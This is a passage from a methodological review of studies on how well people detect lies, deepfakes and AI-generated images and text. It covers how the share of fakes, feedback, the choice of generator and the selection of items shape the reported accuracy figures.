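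Raters can also change in other ways over a session. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, as participants increasingly answered "fake". They attribute the improvement to learning and the decline to fatigue. Both explanations are plausible, but because 98% of the texts were machine-made, readers who simply became more inclined to answer "machine" would also have seemed to improve on the source question. Three quarters of participants rated 22 texts or fewer, so the evidence for fatigue comes from the minority who continued past 30, and they may have differed from the rest. Loth and colleagues randomized the order of the texts, which prevents these changes from affecting the same texts every time but does not stop tired raters from lowering the average. Limiting each session to 20 or 30 items is a simple precaution.

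## Setting the share of fakes or lies

Replacing ten genuine videos with ten deepfakes can change a study's result in two ways. Raters' accuracy on fakes then counts for more in the average, so overall accuracy can change even if nobody judges any video differently. The new mix may also make raters more or less likely to call a video fake.

### How the mix changes accuracy

Because of truth bias, people usually recognize truths more often than lies. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, calls this the veracity effect and credits the idea to Hee Sun Park, then a master's student at the University of Hawaii. In 2001 Park and Levine turned it into a model of what a study with any given mix should find:

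accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

With Bond and DePaulo's averages of 61% accuracy for truths and 47% for lies, the accuracy formula from the first section gives 54% overall when half the statements are lies. Accuracy rises to 59.6% if nine statements in ten are honest and falls to 48.4% if only one in ten is, even though the raters' ability stays the same.

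Some studies of AI-made content have a larger gap between the two success rates, so the share of fakes affects overall accuracy more. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 67.3% of human-written posts but 43.0% of AI-altered ones, with "don't know" counted as a miss. The published counts imply that about three quarters of the judgments were of AI-altered posts, which puts overall accuracy at 49%. With an even split and the same success rates, it would have been 55%.

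| Share of honest or human-written items | Bond and DePaulo's raters | LinkedIn readers | Someone who always answers "honest" or "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.6% | 64.9% | 90% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 50% |
| 25% | 50.5% | 49.1% | 25% |
| 10% | 48.4% | 45.4% | 10% |

The last column shows why 50% is the wrong benchmark for an uneven mix. When nine statements in ten are honest, a person who believed everything would score 90%, so an accuracy of 59.6% is well below the right benchmark, even though it is higher than 54%.

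The share of fakes can determine which of two conditions looks easier. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024), 206 people heard real speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, along with versions in which an actor imitated the president's voice. Some clips were audio only, and others came with the real footage. With audio alone, listeners recognized 75.6% of the real voices and 84.8% of the imitations. With the footage, listeners recognized about 84% of the real voices and 75% of the imitations, presumably because genuine pictures made any voice more believable.

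Because half the clips were imitations, accuracy was 80% for both audio and video, and the footage seemed to make no difference. If only one clip in ten had been an imitation, the same success rates on imitations and genuine clips would have given 77% for audio and 83% for video. With nine imitations in ten, they would have given 84% for audio and 76% for video.

Within a single study, the Park–Levine formula always holds, because overall accuracy is by definition the weighted average of the two success rates. Researchers can test whether those rates stay the same when the mix of truths and lies changes. If they do, plotting accuracy against the base rate should give a straight line. Levine and three colleagues tested this in 2006 with eight base rates, from 0 to 1, and found the predicted line.

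*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. Accuracy again rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages. The average correlation was 0.61, so that share accounted for roughly 37% of the variance in accuracy. It made no difference whether raters took part in the conversation or only watched, or whether they already knew the speaker. The correlation depends on how widely researchers vary the share of honest messages, so it would be smaller across studies that all stay close to an even split.

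Most studies of human lies use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with this practice in mind, using truth-default theory, Levine's account of why people presume honesty. The theory holds that the presumption works well because most communication is honest. On that view, an experiment in which half the speakers lie makes a sensible habit look like a weakness, and its 54% accuracy rate does not carry over to ordinary conversation.

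An even split still has the advantage of measuring raters' accuracy on lies and on truths with equal precision. If a study reports both rates, readers can calculate the overall accuracy for any other mix, provided that raters would behave the same way with that mix.

### When fakes are rare

Research on visual search suggests that the share of fakes or lies in a study may affect how people judge them. People who screen baggage or medical scans miss a larger share of weapons and abnormalities when these are rare, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. They may stop looking too soon, or they may notice something odd but demand stronger evidence before they report it. In signal detection terms, the second explanation is that the threshold rises while sensitivity (d′) stays the same.

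*You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) looked for the effect in identity card checks. Students saw a face beside an ID card and rated, from 1 to 6, whether the two photographs showed the same person. A mismatch represented an impostor carrying someone else's card. The study did not involve AI, but its raters, like those in a deepfake study, had to decide whether small oddities were innocent.

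In the first experiment, 91 students each made 140 decisions, of which 20%, 50% or 80% involved mismatches, and saw a penalty screen after every error. The share of mismatches had no clear effect on overall accuracy or d′, but it did move the students' decision threshold. When impostors were rare, students accepted more of them and wrongly rejected fewer genuine cardholders.

The two photographs of each genuine cardholder in that experiment were taken on the same day, which made real matches unusually obvious. Weatherford and colleagues then used pictures taken at least six months apart (83 students) and selfies at least a year older than the comparison photograph (85 students). They set mismatches at 10%, 50% or 90%, and gave students feedback after every decision, only after errors, or not at all. Rare mismatches now reduced students' ability to tell matches from mismatches, as well as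 shifting their threshold.

When students got feedback, they did better on the common kind of pair and worse on the rare kind. Without feedback, the share of mismatches had no significant effect on accuracy in either experiment, although the threshold still moved in the one with selfies. Weatherford and colleagues point out that two earlier face-matching studies that found no low-prevalence effect also gave no feedback after each decision. This makes sense because raters who never learn the answers have to guess how common impostors are.

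The evidence that the effect disappears without feedback is weak, however. The study combined three shares of mismatches with three kinds of feedback, so each of the nine groups had only about nine students. Students in the 10% mismatch groups saw only ten impostors each. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups that small.

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023), in *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, tested how the rarity of deepfakes affects their detection. Participants watched silent 12-second clips of faces and learned after each answer whether they were right. When half the clips were fake, they caught 73.3% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 28.1% of the real clips. When a fifth were fake, they caught 54.8% of the fakes. Their ability to tell real from fake did not change significantly, but they required stronger evidence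 before answering "fake".

The same experiment included three other difficulties of ordinary browsing, all with an even split.

| Condition | Hit rate | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, half the clips fake | 73.3% | |
| One clip in five fake | 54.8% | Higher threshold for "fake" |
| Only two seconds of video | 65.2% | Lower discrimination and a somewhat higher threshold |
| Blurred, degraded video | 65.5% | Lower discrimination |
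| Counting digits while watching | 67.4% | Lower discrimination |

Rarity cost participants more hits than any of the others, although the clips themselves were just as clear as in the baseline. (The printed statistics for the threshold shift assign the larger value to the two-second clips, but the two values appear to be swapped, since the text describes the shift as larger when fakes were rare.)

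Josephs and colleagues conclude that existing studies overestimate how many deepfakes people would catch online. This is plausible for hit rates, but overall accuracy would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. If discrimination stayed the same, a hit rate of 54.8% implies that participants wrongly flagged only about 14% of the real clips, half the earlier rate. Accuracy would then have risen from about 73% to 80%, which is also the score for calling every clip real, while the share of fakes that participants missed rose from 27% to 45%.

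Raising the threshold was not a mistake either, if participants wanted as many right answers as possible. Under the bell-curve model, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy lies

ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

standard deviations above the midpoint between the two peaks, where p is the share of fakes and ln is the natural logarithm. At an even split this is zero. With a fifth of clips fake and a d′ of 1.2, as the baseline rates imply, it is 1.16. A rater who used that threshold would be right 83% of the time but would catch only 29% of the fakes. The participants moved less than halfway, to about 0.48. If misses matter more than false alarms, as they would for a fraud team, instructions to be as accurate as possible will therefore produce the wrong behavior.

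Rarity seems to matter less when fakes are obvious, because raters have little reason to hesitate. Josephs and colleagues showed a separate group of participants versions of the fakes in which software had exaggerated the flaws, so that faces rippled and warped. The hit rate was 95.1% when half the clips were fake and 94.9% when a fifth were.

The researchers also took the majority answer for each clip. It was correct for 84% of clips in the baseline and 82% when fakes were rare. Only blurring lowered this much, to 72%. A majority vote can stay accurate despite a large drop in individual hit rates because just over half the votes are enough to identify a fake. But with an average hit rate of 54.8%, many fakes must have been close to that threshold, and the result might not hold if fakes were even rarer.

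### Political speeches without feedback

The voice-imitation test was one of five experiments by Groh and colleagues, with 2,215 recruited participants in all. In another, 1,006 people each judged 20 political speeches, presented as transcripts, audio, silent subtitled video or video with sound. Some participants got four fabricated speeches among the 20, and the others got 16. Nobody learned the share of fakes in advance, or the correct answers before the end. Groh and colleagues found that the share of fakes had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

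Participants' behavior changed despite that null result. Those who saw mostly fakes were 7.2 points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones, so they answered "fake" less often to both. This is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect.

Overall accuracy is not very informative here. One can estimate the success rate in each condition from the regression coefficients in Groh and colleagues' preprint (2022) by giving the four formats equal weight.

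| | 20% fabricated | 80% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated speeches flagged | 68% | 62% |
| Real speeches flagged | 35% | 28% |
| d′ | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Overall accuracy | 66% | 64% |

With 20% fabricated, participants correctly judged 65% of real speeches and 68% of fabricated ones. These rates are so close that the Park–Levine formula predicts a change in accuracy of less than two points when the share of fakes rises from 20% to 80%, if behavior stayed the same. The result is therefore not evidence against the model. The estimated difference in accuracy is −1.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −8 to +4. The interval is wide for a sample of 1,006 people because there were only 32 speeches, and the calculation allows for differences between speeches as well as between people.

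Groh and colleagues suggest that participants did not expect so many fakes and were reluctant to call speeches fake. The estimated rates fit this explanation. Participants who saw 80% fakes called about 55% of the speeches fake, but would have called 61% fake if they had judged speeches the way the other group did.

### Whether the results conflict

| Study | Shares of fakes compared | Feedback | Discrimination | "Fake" answers when fakes were rarer |
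|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weatherford and colleagues, first experiment | 20%, 50%, 80% | After errors | No clear change | Fewer |
| Weatherford and colleagues, later experiments | 10%, 50%, 90% | All, errors only or none | Lower | Fewer with feedback, less clear without |
| Josephs and colleagues | 20%, 50% | After every clip | No clear change | Fewer |
| Groh and colleagues | 20%, 80% | None | About the same | More |

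The two deepfake studies agree on discrimination. Their headline results seem to conflict largely because they emphasize different outcomes. Josephs and colleagues focus on the hit rate, which falls whenever raters become more reluctant to say "fake". Groh and colleagues focus on overall accuracy, where gains on one kind of item can cancel losses on the other.

The results for thresholds conflict, since rarer fakes led to fewer "fake" answers in one study and more in the other. The most likely reason is feedback. Josephs and colleagues' participants could learn from their errors that fakes were scarce, while Groh and colleagues' participants had to rely on their own impressions. Weatherford and colleagues' experiments support this explanation because they varied feedback while keeping the photographs the same, but their groups were small and they used ID cards. The deepfake studies also differ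 in other ways, such as whether the speaker is a stranger or a president and whether the clips have sound. An experiment that varied both feedback and the share of fakes with one set of deepfakes would show whether feedback explains the conflict.

A study of how well people can tell fakes from genuine items is safest with an even split of the two and no feedback until the end. A study meant to predict how many fakes people will miss in practice needs a realistic share of fakes and realistic feedback, which is usually sparse and one-sided. As Weatherford and colleagues note, an ID checker may find out about a wrongly rejected customer, because the customer can produce other documents, but will rarely hear about an impostor who got through.

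### Media type and the wording of the question

In Groh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy changed greatly with the format of the speeches but barely with the share of fakes. Their first experiment used voice actors for the fabricated speeches. Its 501 participants knew that half the speeches were fake and received feedback after each one. The experiment that varied the share of fakes used cloned voices from text-to-speech software.

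| Format | Voice actors, with feedback | Cloned voices, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

In both experiments people did best with picture and sound together, which goes against the fear that video is the most deceptive format because people trust what they see. Transcripts were hard partly because the experiments were designed so that half of the real speeches and half of the fabricated ones contradicted the politician's known views. Readers therefore could not rely only on whether a statement sounded in character. When 41,313 visitors to the researchers' website took the first test, they were only 43% accurate on transcripts, but on video they did nearly as well as the recruited participants.

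Accuracy on audio was 16 points lower in the experiment with cloned voices, but that experiment also lacked feedback and differed in other ways. A separate experiment with 302 people isolates the effect of the voices better, because it used the same 16 fabricated videos with both kinds of audio and gave no feedback. Participants caught 83% of the fabricated videos with an actor's voice and 72% with a cloned one. Studies that rank audio among the easiest formats may therefore reflect the voice technology of their time.

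In their last experiment, Groh and colleagues showed 200 people ten speeches each, half of them fabricated, and asked what came to mind rather than whether the speeches were authentic. Participants voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the fabricated videos and 6% of the real ones. For audio the figures were 13.0% and 8.6%, and for transcripts 7.3% and 4.8%.

The hit rate was 32.4%, compared with 70% to 80% when participants were asked directly about similar videos. The false-alarm rate was also lower, and d′ for videos with sound was about 1.1, compared with roughly 1.4 under the direct question. Most of the gap in hit rates therefore comes from what people chose to mention, and a smaller part comes from poorer discrimination.

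The result differs from that of Lewis and colleagues, whose unwarned viewers showed no sign of noticing the one deepfake they saw, which was made by a visual-effects artist. Groh and colleagues' fakes were made mostly by algorithms. Groh and colleagues also showed participants an obviously manipulated video, at random either at the start or at the end. Those who saw it first reported 6.3 points more suspicion of the real speeches. Their suspicion of the fabricated speeches was 7.4 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

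Open questions also require the researchers to decide which remarks count as suspicion. Three of them read every answer and went with the majority. Two found suspicion in 11% of the answers and the third in 22%. Agreement was good for videos but weaker for transcripts, where doubt about whether a politician made a statement is hard to distinguish from doubt about whether the statement is true. A small difference between formats could therefore come from how the researchers classified the answers as much as from the participants.

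### What a flag is worth

Accuracy and hit rates describe raters. Someone who receives their verdicts, such as a moderator or a person testing an AI system, needs to know how likely it is that a flagged item really is deceptive. If p is the share of deceptive items,

chance that a flagged item is deceptive = p × hit rate / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

On Bond and DePaulo's averages, raters flag 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies. If 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, they flag 47 lies and 351 truths, so only 12% of the flagged statements are lies. That share is 55% when half of all the statements are lies and 1.2% when one in a hundred is.

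The table adds two sets of deepfake results and assumes that raters' hit and false-alarm rates stay the same at every base rate.

| Source of the flag | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flag correct if 50% are deceptive | If 10% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo's raters | 47% | 39% | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |
| Josephs and colleagues' baseline | 73.3% | 28.1% | 72% | 22% | 2.6% |
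| Unprompted suspicion of Groh and colleagues' videos | 32.4% | 6% | 84% | 38% | 5.2% |

The 1% column best matches many real settings. Weatherford and colleagues guess that fewer than 1% of air passengers present a fake ID, and Groh and colleagues cite estimates that false stories make up a fraction of a percent of the news. At such rates, nearly every flag is a false alarm, even when the raters do well on a balanced test.

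Unprompted suspicions are the flags in the table most likely to be correct, though they catch the fewest fakes. People who volunteer a doubt have usually seen something they find hard to explain, whereas people who must answer "real" or "fake" also flag items on a faint hunch. For the same reason, it helps to require stronger evidence before flagging an item when fakes are rare. When a fifth of clips were fake, about half of the flags from Josephs and colleagues' participants were correct, based on an estimated false-alarm rate of 14%. If participants had kept flagging clips as they did at baseline, only about 39% of their flags would have been correct.

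A flag multiplies the odds that an item is deceptive by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, whatever the base rate. For Bond and DePaulo's raters that ratio is only 1.2, so their judgments add little information beyond the base rate. The total number of flags is also a poor guide to how common lies are, since these raters would flag 39% of statements if 1% were lies and 43% if half were. Any estimate based on that total has to correct for the raters' errors.

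Asking more people helps less than it would if raters erred independently, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Even with independent errors, at a base rate of 1%, 25 raters would all have to flag a statement before it was more likely than not to be a lie. Levine finds that some people come across as honest and others as dishonest, largely regardless of whether they are lying, so all 25 raters may flag an honest speaker just because the speaker looked nervous.

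## Selecting the machine-made and human-made items

A study's result depends on the items the researchers chose as well as the people who judged them, because some honest speakers strike nearly everyone as liars and some machine-made pictures strike nearly everyone as real. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) showed 104 German-speaking adults 25 photographs and 25 AI-generated images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Differences between images accounted for about 24% of the variation in whether answers were correct, and differences between people for less than 1%. A different set of 50 images could therefore easily have changed the result, whereas a different group of similar people probably would not have changed it much.

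### The generator

According to the paper's abstract, people identified 63.7% of the AI-generated images, but the detailed results show that this figure is the accuracy across all 50 images. Participants recognized about 68% of the AI images and 59% of the photographs. The AI images came from five generators, five from each, and images from some generators were much harder to identify than images from others.

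| Generator | AI images recognized | Overall accuracy if all the fakes had come from it |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 29% | 44% |
| Playground v2.5 | 68% | 64% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 74% | 67% |
| Playground v2 | 83% | 71% |
| Kolors | 87% | 73% |

The last column averages each generator's figure with the 59% for photographs, assuming that people would have judged the photographs the same way regardless of the generator. On that assumption, the same participants could have scored below chance or nearly three in four correct, depending on the generator. Knowing the developer would not have been enough to predict which, because Black Forest Labs developed both FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-schnell.

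Five images are a small sample for judging a generator. Even so, when Högemann and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between images, FLUX.1-dev's images were reliably harder to identify as machine-made than those of three of the other four generators. The gap between FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5 could be due to chance. Participants were largely unaware that FLUX.1-dev's images were fooling them, since their average confidence was only slightly lower for those images (65 out of 100) than for the others (67 to 71).

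The output of newer generators is usually harder to recognize. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (2024) summarizes earlier research in which people could recognize the output of early models but often did no better than chance with later ones. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 language models released between February 2019 and April 2024. Its 2,340 British participants judged short texts for an invented disinformation campaign, such as the opening of a news story or a reply to a tweet. For nine of the models, participants mistook more than half of the texts for human writing. The share was highest for Llama 3, the newest of the 13, at 62%.

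The year of publication is only a rough guide to the age of the generator. Porter and Machery's poetry study appeared in 2024, but its poems came from ChatGPT-3.5, released in 2022. A review that sorts studies by publication date will therefore group results from quite different generators.

Genre also affects accuracy. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them by language models. Accuracy was about 59%, and it varied with both the genre and the model. People did better on structured, factual formats than on more complex genres. To separate the two effects, researchers need every model to write in every genre. If one model wrote all the recipes and another all the essays, a difference in accuracy could come from either the genre or the model.

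Williams and colleagues found smaller differences between topics. Averaged over the 13 models, participants labeled as human 53% of the machine texts that attacked a member of parliament from the left, 48% of those that did so from the right, and 44% of those that spread a false election date in London. Eleven of the models were most convincing when writing social media posts or replies, which give readers few clues about who wrote them.

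### Subject matter and recording conditions

The evidence does not support a fixed ranking of easy and hard image subjects. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, a survey of 1,276 people, accuracy was 46.6% for images of human faces, 49.9% for food, 51.7% for animals and 54.7% for landscapes. A smaller study by Lu and colleagues, which Högemann and colleagues cite, found higher accuracy for images of people (about 65%) than for landscapes (57%). Generators may differ in which subjects they render convincingly, so results for subject matter probably hold only for the generators in the study.

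Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, examined how a picture's content affects whether people can tell it is AI-generated. They put 450 AI images and 149 photographs on a public website, where 37,568 people made more than half a million judgments in the main phase. Visitors recognized 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs. The researchers conclude that fakes are easier to spot in more complex scenes, because a crowd gives a generator more chances to make mistakes than a single face against a blurred background.

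Their averages support this only in part. Accuracy on AI images was 72.7% for portraits, 77.2% for full-length figures, 76.2% for posed groups and 73.4% for candid groups, which they class as the most complex scenes. The researchers left out any image that more than 90% of visitors judged correctly, and they mention that scenes other than portraits were the hardest to generate without obvious flaws. The exclusion may therefore have hidden a larger effect by removing many of the group scenes that were easiest to judge.

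Recording conditions can also help or hinder people. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 AI detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos. Half the videos in each set were deepfakes.

| Videos | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of AI detectors |
|---|---|---|
| DF40, mostly well-framed YouTube footage | 0.743 | 0.610 |
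| CharadesDF, everyday activities that volunteers recorded at home on phones | 0.784 | 0.537 |

The detectors dropped almost to chance on the home recordings, while people did slightly better. Josephs and colleagues found that blurring clips made deepfakes harder to catch, but they blurred finished deepfakes, which hides flaws. Postiglione and colleagues swapped faces in footage that was already poor, so the software had to deal with movement, bad light and half-hidden faces, and it may have made more visible mistakes.

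The study can't confirm that explanation. A different group of 100 people judged each set, and the fakes in DF40 came from ten forgery techniques, while those in CharadesDF came from five face-swapping programs. A gap of four points could easily come from the difference in software. Running the same programs on both kinds of footage and randomly assigning people to the two sets would show how much the recording conditions matter.

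The team's starting point shows how misleading a single item can be. An American judge had asked them for a deepfake of himself chopping wood, and sent a video in which the camera moved and the face was often small or partly out of view. The resulting fakes were hard for both people and detectors to spot. Anyone who tested only those videos would have concluded that amateur footage makes deepfakes harder for people to spot.

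### Prompts and the choice of outputs

The same generator can produce obvious fakes or convincing ones, depending on the prompt. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt made a large difference in the Turing test. For images, Kamali and colleagues found that requests for a portrait of a female faculty member gave consistently convincing results, while requests for a family photo of an astronaut with her husband and two toddlers gave consistently poor ones.

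Researchers then choose which outputs to show. Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look artificial at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, they reran the prompts for 39 of the chosen images and used all 482 results. The chosen images were harder to detect than 84% of the unselected ones. In one example from the generator Stable Diffusion, 37% of answers were correct for the chosen image, compared with 42% to 83% for twelve new images from the same prompt.

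On average, selection lowered accuracy by 8 points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly. These averages depend heavily on which images were among the 39. Selection lowered accuracy by 31 points where accuracy on the chosen image was between 30% and 50%, but by only 4 points where it was above 80%. The researchers drew the 39 from every band of accuracy, so the sample may contain a larger share of very convincing images than the full set. In addition, different visitors judged the unselected images, in a later phase of the experiment.

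An older experiment gives cleaner evidence because the researchers varied only the method of selection. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, the first two lines of poems by professional poets. They picked the best of the model's continuations for one group of readers and chose at random from the same continuations for another. Readers saw each machine poem beside the original and could earn money by telling which was which.

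Readers were right 65.5% of the time with randomly selected poems and 53.7% with chosen ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 17 percentage points. Discrimination (d′) fell from 0.56 to 0.13, so a study that used only chosen poems would have suggested that readers could barely tell GPT-2 from Maya Angelou.

Poems by later models can pass as human with less selection by researchers. According to *GPT Poetry*, Porter and Machery used the first five poems that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in the style of each poet, and readers still did slightly worse than chance. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers coached a model in a poetry workshop and then had it write 30 poems from a plain prompt. Fifty readers each judged a random selection of six poems. They labeled 52% of the model's poems as human, and 54% of those by established poets. When a model's ordinary output is this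 convincing, a result near chance does not imply that anyone picked the best examples.

The bell-curve model can show roughly how strong the effect of selection can be. Suppose that d′ is 1 for a generator's ordinary output, and that a quarter of the variation in how suspicious its images look comes from the images themselves, which is close to the 24% that Högemann and colleagues found for correct answers. Suppose also that researchers can always identify the most convincing image in a batch, and that half the items are real.

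| Fakes in the study | Expected accuracy of unbiased raters |
|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs, plus one obvious failure in every five | 72% |
| Ordinary outputs, chosen at random | 69% |
| The most convincing of every two | 64% |
| The most convincing of every five | 59% |
| The most convincing of every ten | 55% |

Real researchers are less reliable at picking the best items, so the same amount of selection would have a smaller effect. Even so, a paper that mentions only "AI-generated images" could match any of these rows.

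### Failures and exclusions

Generators also produce outputs that fool nobody. Some of the language models that Williams and colleagues tested refused to write disinformation, and the study kept these refusals among its items. The results for two models, Llama 2 and Gemma, therefore split into two clusters. Almost nobody took the refusals for human writing, but many people took the other texts for it. Without the refusals, both models would have been among the most convincing in the study.

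A few failed outputs, such as refusals, can reverse a study's conclusion. If readers take 60% of a model's normal texts for human writing but none of its refusals, and a fifth of the items are refusals, the average falls to 48%. The model then appears to fall short of a 50% benchmark, even though its normal texts pass it.

Whether a study should keep failed outputs depends on how the fakes would reach people. A fraudster who writes one careful message would discard a refusal and try again, so a study of that threat should leave refusals out and use the best outputs. An automated account that posts whatever its model produces would post the failures too. Williams and colleagues make the related point that a model which often refuses is of little use for a large campaign. A study can cover both cases by reporting the failure rate separately from the results for successful outputs.

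Researchers sometimes remove items after seeing the results. Kamali and colleagues' 90% cutoff removed 68 of the 450 AI images but only four photographs. If visitors recognized those 68 images 95% of the time on average, including them would raise accuracy on AI images from 76% to about 79%. The exclusion was sensible because the researchers wanted to study ambiguous pictures, but the 76% does not cover all the AI images they showed.

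For their analysis of visual flaws, they used only the 218 images that people classified correctly less than 80% of the time. They sorted the flaws into types, including anatomical ones such as extra fingers, stylistic ones such as waxy skin, and functional ones such as slack guitar strings. Accuracy was between 64% and 65% for each of these three types. The cutoff had already removed the images with the most obvious errors, so these similar results don't show that the type of flaw makes no difference.

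The type of flaw mattered when viewing time was short. Accuracy on images with functional flaws was 55% when visitors had one second to look and rose by 18 points with unlimited time. For anatomical and stylistic flaws, accuracy rose by 11 points. Two sets of fakes could therefore be equally hard to identify at a glance but not under careful inspection.

### The human-made comparison set

Usually, half the items in a study are human-made, and raters can misjudge these just as badly as the machine-made ones. Researchers match the two sets mainly to remove differences unrelated to who or what made the items. If all the machine-made essays were about climate policy and all the human ones about football, a rater who learned the sources of a few could classify the rest by topic.

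Matching on topic is fairly simple when researchers start with one set and derive the other from it. Kamali and colleagues collected photographs, then prompted the generators for similar scenes. Williams and colleagues gave people and models the same writing tasks. Even then, the human texts may not represent what readers normally encounter. The writers in the Williams study were another research team, and they produced 15 versions of each item, which may have made their tweets sound less natural than tweets from people with a real complaint. Participants judged texts by two of the models to be human more often than the team's texts.

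The length of the items needs the same care. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), people correctly identified the authorship of short survey answers 76% of the time, but the odds of a correct judgment fell by 6.1% with each additional word. At that rate, ten more words would reduce accuracy from 76% to about 63%. This is surprising because a longer text should contain more clues, and something else about the longer answers may explain it. Whatever the cause, if a study's machine-written answers are longer than its human-written ones, the effect of length will be confounded with the effect of authorship.

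Whether to match the items on quality is harder to decide. If a machine writes worse poems than people do, poor quality is a legitimate clue, and choosing equally poor human poems would hide readers' ability to use it. But a machine's poems can also look good because the human poems are weak. In their first experiment, Köbis and Mossink compared GPT-2 with untrained writers who had a few minutes to finish a poem. They selected the machine's poems themselves and required them to show poetic features such as rhyme or rhythm, but did not require this of the human poems. Readers identified the source correctly 50.2% of the time.

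In the second experiment, which used poems by professional poets, judges were right 53.7% of the time when the researchers again chose the machine's poems. That experiment also used a larger version of GPT-2, so better human poems may not be the only reason the result changed. The best comparison is usually with whatever the machine would replace or imitate in practice, such as students' ordinary essays in a study of cheating at school.

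People can find AI items more convincing than real ones even when the two are closely matched. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) tested 124 White Americans on White faces, half of them photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2, an older face generator. Each AI face had a matching photograph of someone of the same gender with a similar pose and expression. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human but only 51.1% of the real ones. Their d′ was −0.49, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

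The researchers point to the generator's training data, in which about 69% of the faces were White. A generator reproduces common patterns, so its White faces may look unusually average, and people may mistake an average face for a familiar, real one. In an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid, which Miller and colleagues reanalyzed, participants judged 69.5% of White AI faces and 52.2% of real White faces to be human. For faces of other races, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%. Accuracy was about 41% for White faces and 50% for the rest, so the racial mix of the images alone could change overall accuracy by up to nine points.

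Researchers had screened the AI faces in this set to remove any with obvious flaws. Miller and colleagues defend the screening by arguing that people who use such faces online screen them too. That is reasonable, but the screening means that their result applies to selected faces. They criticize another study of AI faces for choosing especially realistic ones, which would have biased it towards the same finding.

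Real items can also be so familiar that correct answers reflect knowledge of the item rather than skill at detecting fakes. Visitors to Kamali and colleagues' website could tick a box if they had seen an image before, and the researchers discarded those answers. Photographs accounted for 62% of the discarded answers, and visitors most often recognized a portrait of Martin Luther King Jr. Readers in the GPT-2 experiment also did better when they could name the poets.

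### Making sure that human items are human

A researcher who collects essays from the internet today can't assume that people wrote them without AI help. Filtering the essays with an AI detector can bias the results, because the detector will sometimes reject genuine human texts, and these are likely to be the ones that most resemble machine prose. The remaining texts look more obviously human than human writing in general.

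Suppose raters wrongly label 40 of 100 human texts as machine-made. A detector rejects 20 of the texts, including 12 of those 40. Raters get 28 of the remaining 80 wrong, so the false-alarm rate falls from 40% to 35% even though the raters are no better. Keeping only the machine texts that the detector flags would bias the study in the same direction, because it would remove fakes that are good enough to pass.

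The size of this bias depends on whether detectors and people flag the same texts, which they may not. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, found essentially no agreement between five human raters and any of three detectors. Without agreement, screening would have little effect on raters' accuracy but would still discard good items.

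Detectors are also too unreliable to establish who wrote a text. Two that Kalashnikova and colleagues tested were right 88% of the time. Cheng and colleagues dropped another before their study began because it often misclassified human writing as machine-written. They relied on publication dates instead, using the introductions of 30 medical articles from before ChatGPT existed. Their three remaining detectors still attributed between 1.6% and 6.5% of this text to AI, on average.

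If the human-written texts are old, readers may be able to identify a model's text by its references to recent events or its newer vocabulary. If a study needs current writing, researchers can confirm that it is human-made by watching people write it or recording their keystrokes. For photographs, they can check the photographer, date and publisher, as Kamali and colleagues did.

### Mixed authorship

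Many texts now have both a human and a machine author, so a yes-or-no question about authorship does not suit them. Cheng and colleagues created five versions of each of their 30 introductions, with increasing amounts of help from ChatGPT-4o. Each rater saw one version of each introduction and had to say which of the five it was. The table also gives the average share of each version that one detector, ZeroGPT, attributed to AI.

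| Version | Source of the ideas | Source of the wording | Raters correct | ZeroGPT's AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Person | Person | 17% | 6.5% |
| Checked for spelling and punctuation | Person | Person, with corrections | 23% | 20.2% |
| Edited for grammar, structure and readability | Person | Both | 30% | 43.1% |
| Written from bullet points of the original | Person | Machine | 17% | 89.9% |
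| Written from the title alone | Machine | Machine | 10% | 92.5% |

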